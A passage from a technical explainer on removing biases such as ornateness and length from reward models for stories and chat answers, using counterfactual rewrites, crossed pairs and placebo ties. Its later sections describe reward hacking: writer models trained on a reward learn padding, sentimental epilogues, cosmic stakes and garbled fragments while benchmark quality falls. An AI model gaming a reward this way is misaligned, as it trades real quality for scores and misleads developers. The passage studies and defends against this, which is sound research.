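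The second rewrite may also fail to return the attribute being changed to its original level. Reber and colleagues' published samples include an answer listing the advantages of solid-state drives. The original scored 0.134, a longer rewrite 0.174, and the version shortened again 0.163. Comparing the two rewrites would attribute only 0.010 of the 0.040 gain to length, but the shortened version still explains a point that the original only listed, so it may be longer than the original. In another sample, the original called bouillabaisse "one great example of a seafood soup", although its label was "not positive". The positive rewrite made the soup "wonderful", and the rewrite back made it "disappointing". Single rewriting gives an effect of 0.002 and double rewriting gives 0.052, because the second change was much larger than the first. Ornateness is also a matter of degree, so the developer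 should measure it in all three texts and keep only stories whose third version is about as ornate as the first.

The second assumption looks doubtful for a story that relies on its narrator's voice, because polish may harm such a story more than others. The harm cancels if it is the same for both rewrites of the story, but it biases the estimate if it depends on ornateness. Suppose the plain version loses 0.3 points when the model smooths out the narrator's roughness, while the ornate version has no roughness to lose. If ornateness adds 0.2 points in the author's own prose, double rewriting will give an estimate of 0.5. The 0.5 estimate is correct for polished prose, and it may be more useful to a developer because a writer model's drafts are usually polished.

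### Training on double rewrites

RATE measures an existing reward model. Reber and colleagues did not train on their rewrites, and they leave open how a measured effect carries over to a language model trained on the reward. But a developer could use the two rewrites of each story as a training pair. Both would be rewrites (m = 1), so t would drop out and the reward model could no longer predict the label from whether a text was rewritten.

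In training, however, a reward model can learn from any regular difference that remains between the texts in a pair. If all the source texts are plain, the plain text in every pair has passed through the rewriting model twice and the ornate one only once, so the reward model could learn to tell them apart by the number of passes. Starting half the pairs from ornate stories prevents this. The pairs also need new labels, because the original readers compared the source with the first rewrite, not the two rewrites with each other. If both rewrites have lost the narrator's irony, readers may rate them equal even though the source was better than either.

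The greater drawback is that neither text in a pair is human prose. A reward model could learn from such pairs to ignore ornateness in machine prose and still favour it in published fiction. This matters less if the reward model will only score a writer model's drafts. Otherwise, the training data also need human prose, such as pairs of two human stories.

### Mixing models, directions and placebos

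Using several rewriting models makes each model's signature less predictive of the label but doesn't remove the drift they share. Choosing the model that changes the text least may help more. In van Nuenen's study, the average change across 13 measures was 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4 and 1.45 for Gemini. The choice of model can also affect the quality of the pairs. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, in Crome, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, still above the 82.5% of the competing RRM.

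Rewriting in both directions also counters the shared drift. If the developer labels the pairs as ties, plain sources require 2b + t = 0 and ornate sources require 2b − t = 0, so both weights must be zero. Crome does something similar with preference labels. Its rewrite is the chosen text when it improves an answer and the rejected text when it weakens one. With equal numbers of each, whether a text was rewritten doesn't predict its label. But a model may write smoothly when improving a text and clumsily when damaging one, and a reward model can learn to tell these apart.

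Placebo rewrites can also be used as training data. Labeling a source text and its placebo as a tie requires t = 0, whatever the traces are, and keeps human prose in one half of the pair. In the example at the start of this section, the crossed pair already required b = 0, so adding a placebo tie would leave the reward model no way to fit the "worse" label on the ornate rewrite. Poor accuracy on pairs labeled this way would then be a sign that the label may be false. Srivastava and colleagues' paraphrased ties in Crome were close to placebos. They objected that paraphrasing risks changing the content and that its variations don't resemble those in the texts a reward model scores in use. The lack of resemblance matters less for placebos, which only have to contain the same traces as the other rewrites. The risk of changed content is a reason to have blind readers confirm the ties.

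Some features can be changed without a language model. *DynaCF* creates its counterfactuals with simple substitutions and other rules, and keeps only those that stay close to the original. In fiction, such rules work for replacing character names or phrases from a list, but they can't make a narrator lyrical.

### Expert edits of machine drafts

All these methods have a machine change an existing text. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) instead uses paragraphs that a language model wrote and a professional writer then improved. The original paragraph is the rejected text and the edited version is the chosen one, so the trace of editing is now in the chosen text instead of the rejected one. The two versions share much of their wording, unlike the human and machine stories in StoryReward's failed first attempt.

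The pairs came from *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, which produced 1,282 of them. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long and come from fiction and non-fiction, and each version has a quality score from 1 to 10. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM) on 1,000 of the pairs. The best version, built on the small language model ModernBERT-Large, learned both to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict a single paragraph's score.

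They tested it on five sets of pairs. They also ran Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, on the same sets and took the text it rated as more human-looking to be its choice. The table counts each pair once.

| Test set | What it compares | Pairs | WQRM, % | Pangram, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Award-winning authors and machine imitations | 560 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
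| Art or Artifice | Machine stories, with a human one in a quarter of pairs | 72 | 80.6 | 72.6 |
| LAMP-test | Machine drafts, unedited or edited by people or machines | 603 | 72.6 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and imitations by writing students | 150 | 67.3 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | Two machine answers, judged by the public | 1,959 | 51.0 | 48.4 |
| Average | | | 74.3 | 65.0 |

The first row is not evidence that WQRM measures quality, since a detector does just as well. On edited drafts, WQRM beats the detector by 16 points, so it must have learned something about the edits, though it was trained on pairs of the same kind. Style Mimic is the cleanest test, because people wrote both texts. WQRM got about 101 of its 150 pairs right (67%), but seven versions built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and trained on the same edits scored between 35.6% and 54.3%. The Style Mimic labels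 assume that the famous author always wrote the better paragraph.

Moving the trace of editing to the chosen side therefore doesn't remove the shortcut, because in these pairs, as in StoryReward's, the chosen text is the one with more human wording. A preference for human prose also doesn't reliably transfer to longer texts. Xia and colleagues measured 24.0% for WQRM on StoryRMB, which is about chance, although a model that always picked the human story where there was one would have done clearly better.

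The human study is more encouraging. For each of 100 machine drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, Chakrabarty and colleagues generated 20 machine-edited versions and discarded any that WQRM scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edit and the edit WQRM scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers' preferences matched WQRM's scores in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. Machines had written all three texts, so WQRM couldn't have succeeded by detecting which one a human wrote, though it may have given the least machine-like text the highest score.

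Human editors leave traces of their own and miss some of the machine's. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited machine drafts to match their personal style. The edited texts had five times as many contractions, but the editors often left in words that readers associate with language models. If the edited text were the chosen one in a preference pair, the contractions would help identify it, but the leftover words would not because they would appear in both texts. These editors were trying to match their own style, so professional writers editing for quality may leave different traces.

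Expert-edited pairs also contain no text that a person wrote from scratch. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that this limited WQRM's ability to reward better human writing. For a later analysis, they retrained it with 100 added paragraphs by award-winning authors and 80 that graduate writing students had published in literary magazines. They scored every award-winner's paragraph 10 and every student's 7.5, based on authorship rather than quality, so the retrained model may also have learned to recognise whatever distinguishes the two groups.

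## Training on the pairs and testing the reward

Before training on the checked pairs, a developer must decide how many rewrites to mix with ordinary preference pairs, whether to start from an existing reward model, and which stories to hold back for testing. Measuring the finished reward model's accuracy is not enough, because some faults appear only when a writer model trains on its scores. Most evidence on these choices comes from chat answers. The main exception is Dynalize, a 2026 experiment that trained a writer model on the LitBench reward.

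### How many rewrites to mix in

The number of rewrites matters most when their label is "worse". Take the 200 ordinary pairs from earlier that gave ornateness a weight of b = 0.5. Add n rewrites that are two units more ornate than their source texts and just as good. With the same straight-line approximation, training settles at

b = 96 / (192 + 4n) if the label is a tie

b = (96 − 4n) / (192 + 4n) if the label is "rewrite is worse"

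| Rewrites added to 200 ordinary pairs | Share of the mix | b with tie labels | b with "worse" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 11% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.24 | −0.27 |
| 100 | 33% | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.10 | −0.71 |

Too many accurate ties do little harm, since they move b towards zero and never past it. With "worse" labels, 24 rewrites happen to cancel the bias, and each one after that penalizes ornateness more. At 200, the excellent ornate story again scores below the mediocre plain one. The developer can't calculate the right number in advance, because it depends on the size of the bias. It is safer to add negatives in small steps and stop when the scores match readers' judgments on a separate set of rewrites.

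Rewrites made up about a third of StoryReward's training pairs, while new pairs of all kinds made up about 70% of Crome's.

A story's source text, its rewrites and placebos, and any ordinary pair that includes the source text must all go into the same split, either training or test. If a developer makes five pairs from each story and randomly assigns 90% of all pairs to training, nearly every test pair will have at least one other pair from the same story in training. The chance of having none is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The reward model may learn from those training pairs that the source text is preferred, and it would then look accurate on the test pair without having learned anything about the target feature. Stories written for the same prompt should also go into the same split. In the Dynalize experiment, Baldo and colleagues looked for repeated patterns in stories for 971 prompts that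 the writer model had not seen in training.

### Five biases in chat answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, and double rewriting, as in RATE, turned each answer into a test pair of one altered version with the feature and one version without it.

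Three people judged each pair. They were crowd-workers for four of the features, but the vagueness questions concerned language research, so three of the researchers judged those themselves. The study compares their majority choice with the reward model's choice in two ways:

- skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the altered answer the higher score
- miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently

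Suppose people prefer the altered answer in 30 of 100 pairs and a reward model does so in 60. The skew is 60%, which is 30 points above the human figure. Miscalibration is at least 30%, and would reach 90% if the model's 60 pairs included none of the 30 where people preferred the altered answer. A developer needs both numbers, because even a model whose skew matched the human figure exactly could have a miscalibration of 60% if it favoured the altered answer in 30 pairs where people did not.

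The study covered four open reward models trained on the same preference data. On average, the models favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in 33.7%. The models favoured the answer with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did so in 20.9%. The training data tilted only slightly towards jargon, with the answer that used it winning 54.4% of the time when the other did not.

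To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took ordinary pairs in which neither answer had the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer once to add the feature and left the chosen answer unchanged. Only the test pairs were doubly rewritten.

The label on such a pair is fairly reliable, because the altered answer had already been rejected before GPT-4o rewrote it. But the two answers differ in quality and content as well as in the feature. If the chosen answer is one unit better and the rejected one has gained two units of the feature, the chosen answer's reward is higher by a − 2b − t, where a, b and t are the weights on quality, the feature and traces of GPT-4o's rewriting. Training can increase that difference by rewarding quality more, by penalising the feature or by penalising the traces. Penalising the traces alone would have changed skew very little, because both texts in each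 test pair had them.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The results varied widely by feature.

| Feature | Rewrites used | Ordinary pairs added | Change in skew, points | Change in miscalibration, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | 0 | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
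| Jargon | 750 | 250 | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | 0 | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | 0 | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List formatting | 750 | 250 | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The improvement in miscalibration came entirely from vagueness and jargon. The change for length could easily be due to chance. Miscalibration rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to over-correction. Before fine-tuning, the models favored lists about as much as people did and flattery less than people did, yet fine-tuning reduced both preferences. A developer can avoid this by comparing the reward model's preferences with readers' before correcting it, and leaving alone any feature on which they already agree.

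The human verdicts on length are also unreliable. The study's agreement score gives a pair 1 if all three judges agreed and 2/3 if two did, so it can't fall below 66.7%. Length scored 71.9%, so the judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs, less than the 25% expected if they were choosing at random. On vagueness, they were unanimous on about 57%. Some of the miscalibration on length therefore comes from disagreement among people, which no training could remove.

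The correction needed little data. These reward models had already trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, and a thousand more noticeably shifted them. In another run, training on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 rewrites for each, cut miscalibration by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, nearly as much as correcting each feature separately. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a writer model on the corrected rewards.

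### Varying length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, did take that further step. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They also created separate rewrites for length and for content. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Select 50,000 pairs of chat answers in which the preferred answer, A, is clearly longer than the other, B.
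2. Have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Content-fixed rewrites keep the meaning but match the length of the other answer. Length-fixed rewrites keep the length but change the content, for example by removing details.
3. Have a reward model score the original pair and the pairs with altered length. If its choice reverses in more than half of these comparisons, call the pair length-biased.
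4. From each length-biased pair, create training pairs in which B beats the shortened A, and in which an original answer beats its version with worse content.

The third step flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs. The flagged pairs produced 412,286 training pairs, about 17 each, so the training data are less varied than one would expect from their number.

The label "B beats the shortened A" is hard to defend. The original data marked A as the better answer, and the shortened A is supposed to keep all of its content. The only basis for the new label is that the reward model ranked A above B before the shortening and below B afterwards. If annotators preferred A for its content, the label is false. The scoring model was OpenLLaMA-3B, which the paper elsewhere describes as an unaligned base model, and a model that judges quality poorly may reverse its rankings for reasons unrelated to length. The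 check on the rewrites also looks lenient, since an automatic classifier accepted about 99% of them, whereas people accepted only about two thirds of the edited stories in *Finding Flawed Fictions*.

Kim and colleagues trained three reward models on these pairs. One started from the base language model. The other two started from an existing reward model; one updated all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the network and training small matrices added to it. The second column of the table covers only pairs from a public chat site in which people preferred the much shorter answer. The last two columns describe writer models trained on each reward. The win rate is measured against another small chat model and statistically corrected for length.

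| Reward model | Accuracy when the shorter answer was better, % | RewardBench average, % | Its Chat part, % | Writer's win rate, % | Average length of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, uncorrected | 24.9 | 48.6 | 71.8 | 19.0 | 2,048 |
| Existing model, all weights updated | 49.3 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 37.2 | 1,118 |
| Existing model, LoRA | 24.8 | 49.7 | 73.2 | not trained | |
| Started from the base model | 50.8 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 36.1 | 1,072 |

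Kim and colleagues conclude that the correction reduces length bias without harming general performance, but their pair tests don't support the claim about general performance. Random scores would get about 50% on each of these accuracy measures. The correction raised the first from 24.9% and lowered accuracy on chat from 71.8%, both to about chance. On the harder RewardBench 2, the paper gives an average of 25.0% for the uncorrected model, but the model's five category scores average 29.3%, which would be the best result. The length test in the second column, like Crome's, can't detect over-correction, as *Reward Bias Substitution* points out.

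The writer models are better evidence. Their length-corrected win rate nearly doubled, a gain of 18 points. Without the correction it still rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, although the answers were only about half as long. A reward that scored at random would not have produced these gains. Shortness alone doesn't seem to explain them either. A writer trained with ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model, wrote even shorter answers and won only 12.2%, though that run may have failed. The length correction is imperfect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which asking one model for different lengths moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%, but that change is much smaller than the gain here. All the writer models came from one small language model, and the paper did not track whether they picked up other bad habits.

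### Fine-tuning or starting afresh

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning all the weights and starting from the base model gave nearly the same results. LoRA left the length bias unchanged, which they attribute to a limit of partial fine-tuning. But LoRA substantially changed the preferences of Bharadwaj and colleagues' models. One difference is that Kim and colleagues froze the layer that outputs the score, so LoRA may work well enough if that layer can change too.

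The larger danger in fine-tuning is that the model gets worse at judging quality. Rewrites constrain b but barely constrain a, so a can drift if the training data leaves out ordinary pairs. That may be why accuracy on chat collapsed after training on 412,286 counterfactual pairs, while RewardBench results hardly changed after training on a thousand. The two studies used different models and labels, so this explanation is only plausible.

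A developer who has the original preference pairs can train a new reward model on those and the rewrite pairs together. Someone with only a finished reward model can fine-tune it on a few hundred rewrites per feature, mixed with ordinary pairs from a similar source, and check its accuracy on ordinary stories during training.

A reward model for stories also needs a longer input limit than one for chat answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues cut off every training text at 512 tokens, about 400 words. With that limit, the reward model would receive the same text for a long story and a version with a new ending.

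### What carries over to fiction

Changing each property separately also works well for stories. A developer could take one good plain story and produce an ornate version, a version with a damaged plot, and a version with both changes. If the ornate version with the intact plot is as good as the original, the two form a tie. That ornate version and the plain one with the damaged plot form a crossed pair. Few developers will get four usable versions of every story, but even a small number of complete sets would separate quality from ornateness directly.

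Kim and colleagues' editing rules work poorly for creative writing. One rule changes content at a fixed length by replacing figurative expressions with literal ones. In a story, this changes the style, and it improves an overloaded passage. To change length while keeping the content, they insert filler or repeat sentences, which slows a scene down.

The human preferences may not carry over to stories either. People disliked jargon and vagueness in answers to questions, but a pompous narrator needs jargon, and some endings are vague on purpose. A developer therefore has to compare the reward model's scores with readers' preferences again, this time on stories.

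Length, too, deserves credit in some texts and not in others. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the method in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, by Bu, Huo and colleagues, scores length separately from quality and learns from the prompt how much length should count. A judge preferred the resulting chat model's answers to an uncorrected model's in 37% of comparisons and preferred the uncorrected model's in 28%. The resulting model's answers were also shorter. The same approach would suit fiction, where one prompt may ask for a story that fits on a postcard and another for the decline of a family over three generations.

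### A test set for the finished reward

A corrected reward can pass every test on a fixed set of texts and still train a bad writer model. Suppose a reward no longer responds to ornateness but adds 0.4 points for a sentimental epilogue. If none of the test stories has an epilogue, the bonus will not affect the reward's measured accuracy, but training will teach the writer model to add a sentimental epilogue to every story.

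*Reward Bias Substitution* proves mathematically that results on a fixed test set can't establish how training on a corrected reward will turn out. It constructs four starting models that respond differently to training on the same corrected reward. The first improves without picking up a new bad habit, the second improves but picks one up, the third picks one up without improving, and the fourth gets worse without picking one up. The test results are identical in all four cases, and would be even if the tester knew the true quality of every text.

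The same paper shows this happening in a small chat model trained with a penalty on length. As the penalty grew, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had neither effect. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who tested only that would have called the correction a success. This correction was a penalty rather than a set of rewrites, but removing any one shortcut can make another more rewarding.

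A test set for a story reward therefore needs several parts.

| Test | What it contains | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out rewrites | New source texts with rewrites in both directions, doubly rewritten pairs and placebos, some from an unfamiliar rewriting model | The bias remains, or the reward penalises only rewriter traces |
| Crossed pairs | Good ornate stories against weak plain ones, and good long stories against weak short ones | Over-correction |
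| Features never trained on | Pairs that differ in, for example, the share of dialogue, first-person narration or sentimental endings | The bias has moved to another feature |
| Human texts only | Pairs of stories by people, ranked by readers | The reward has learned to detect machine prose |
| Optimised stories | The reward's top choices among many drafts, and stories from a writer model at several stages of training | Reward hacking |

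The developer should report each part separately. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the example of the top-ranked model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers. The model scored 89.0% when style favoured the better answer and 46.6% when style favoured the worse one, but its headline average was 70.1%. An over-corrected reward would show the opposite pattern and could have the same average.

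The correlation between a feature and the score should also be measured among answers to the same prompt. When *Reward Bias Substitution* applied a published length correction to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. But within prompts, the four strongest models now gave shorter answers higher scores. During training, a writer model's drafts compete with other drafts for the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that will affect the model.

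A hundred pairs per feature are enough to find a large bias but not to measure a small improvement. If two separate samples of 100 pairs each give a result near 50%, the margin of error on their difference is about 14 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 770 pairs in each sample. Scoring the same pairs before and after the correction usually requires fewer pairs.

Correction can also stretch or compress the scores without changing any ranking. If every score doubles, so does the difference between a draft and its group's average, and training pushes the writer model harder. The developer should compare the spread of scores before and after correction, and rescale them if it has changed. Otherwise a corrected reward may look better only because it trained the writer model more gently.

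For the last test in the table, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends at least two starting models from different families. One writer model should train on the old reward and another on the new one, for the same number of steps. Readers who don't know which reward each model trained on then compare their stories at several points in training, because a writer model can improve for a while before it gets worse. A benchmark can provide frequent checks between rounds of reading, provided the model judging it wasn't used to build the reward.

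### Dynalize: a writer model trained on the LitBench reward

Baldo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a story reward, but used a benchmark instead of readers. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on 12,414 LitBench prompts and scored its output with LitBench's own reward model. At intervals, the Qwen model wrote 96 stories for EQ-Bench Creative Writing, and the language model GLM 5.2 marked them on 22 criteria.

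The LitBench reward rose throughout the run, while the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the end. This was the run in which the writer model put "galactic" into almost every story. The reward never scored the model's reasoning, but the share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum LitBench came from, grew from 1% to 59%.

Dynalize is their method for catching such habits during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories with their reward scores and looks for a fault that the high-scoring ones share. If it finds a new one, it writes a description, which joins a list of active penalties. A smaller model then checks every new story against the list, and the training score becomes

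score = reward − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A story with a reward of 12.0 and two of the listed faults scores 11.0, so it now loses to a story with a reward of 11.4 and none of these faults. A penalty is removed from the list when no recent story triggers it.

With Dynalize, the EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5. The LitBench reward rose less than it did without penalties, averaging 10.9 over the last part of training compared with 12.2. The table gives all 15 penalties from the creative-writing run.

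| Step | Fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles |
| 15 | Garbled fragments, such as stray foreign characters in mid-sentence |
| 25, 45 | Excessive length, with extra scenes and epilogues |
| 30 | Excessive length from repeating the same kind of confrontation |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to a cosmic scale the prompt doesn't call for |
| 50 | Sentimental reflection that continues long after the story has ended |
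| 55 | Characters who deliver philosophical lectures |
| 85 | An invented society that exists only as a metaphor for one emotional lesson |
| 90 | A line from the prompt repeated as a refrain |
| 95 | An opponent who is won over at once by a short speech |
| 100 | A plot that turns into the history of a movement or institution |
| 110 | A character or thing whose name changes partway through |
| 135 | A twist revealing that a guilty act was secretly heroic |
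| 175 | Invented logs, ledgers or official documents inserted in the prose |
| 180 | Revelations that follow one another without a pause |

Most of these faults lie in plot, dialogue and structure, and none concerns rare words or stock phrases, so rewrites that changed only vocabulary or clichés would not have trained the reward to catch them. Length is among the faults even though Fein and colleagues had balanced LitBench for it. The instructions to GLM 5.2 mention length as a typical fault, which may have made it quicker to find. The reward probably missed the garbled fragments because people wrote LitBench's stories, so its training data had no such fragments to learn from. Rewrites of human stories would not have supplied any.

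Part of the gain on EQ-Bench may reflect GLM 5.2's own preferences, because that model both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark. Baldo and colleagues also tested Dynalize on counselling replies, where two other judges confirmed the advantage, but they report no other judge for the stories and no human readers.

### Retraining the reward on known exploits

In the counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward with more data. They had trained the reward model on about 30,000 items based on clinical psychologists' judgments. They added about 15,000 pairs aimed at the exploits that Dynalize had found, retrained the reward model, and used it to train a new writer model. Accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Dynalize found 15 penalties in this run, most of them different from the earlier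 ones, according to the paper.

Some are very similar, though. Both lists include replies that ask several questions at once and replies that restate the patient's words at length before asking anything. The retraining therefore seems to have failed both to fully remove the exploits it was aimed at and to prevent new ones.

This is weaker evidence against counterfactual rewrites than it may seem, because each of the 15,000 pairs consisted of two separate replies that the writer model had produced for the same conversation, one with a listed fault and one without, rather than a reply and its rewrite. Two such replies also differ in content, tone and length, so the pair doesn't isolate the fault as the reason for the preference. The chosen reply also had to be in the top quarter of the old reward's scores, which may have passed on the old reward's other biases. Rewrites that removed only the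 fault might have worked better on the known exploits, but they would still not have covered the unknown ones.

### Correcting the reward beforehand, or penalising faults during training

Correcting the reward model beforehand lets readers decide what counts as a fault, and in which stories. Crossed pairs can teach the model that a feature is welcome when the story justifies it. A Dynalize penalty, by contrast, applies to every story that matches its description. The penalty on inserted documents could penalize a story told in letters and logs, the one on refrains could penalize a ballad, and a penalty on villains who reform overnight could penalize *A Christmas Carol*. A corrected reward can also serve many writer models and can choose between finished drafts, where there is no training run to monitor.

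Nobody has to foresee an exploit to penalize it during training, because the penalties respond to what the writer model is doing. The developer can add one without retraining the reward or restarting the run. But a fault has to spread before GLM 5.2 can detect it in a sample of 32 stories, and having a second model read every story takes computing time. The fixed deduction may also be too small. If an epilogue adds 0.8 points to the reward, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves a gain of 0.3.

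Correcting the reward beforehand makes most sense for features that are already known to mislead it and that readers can judge, such as ornate vocabulary. Penalties are better suited to faults that appear afterwards, and the faults they uncover can become target features for the next round of rewrites. A program could easily isolate several of these by deleting an epilogue, a refrain or an invented ledger without changing any other sentence, though Baldo and colleagues did not try this. Neither version would contain traces of a rewriting model, and readers could judge whether each cut improved the story.
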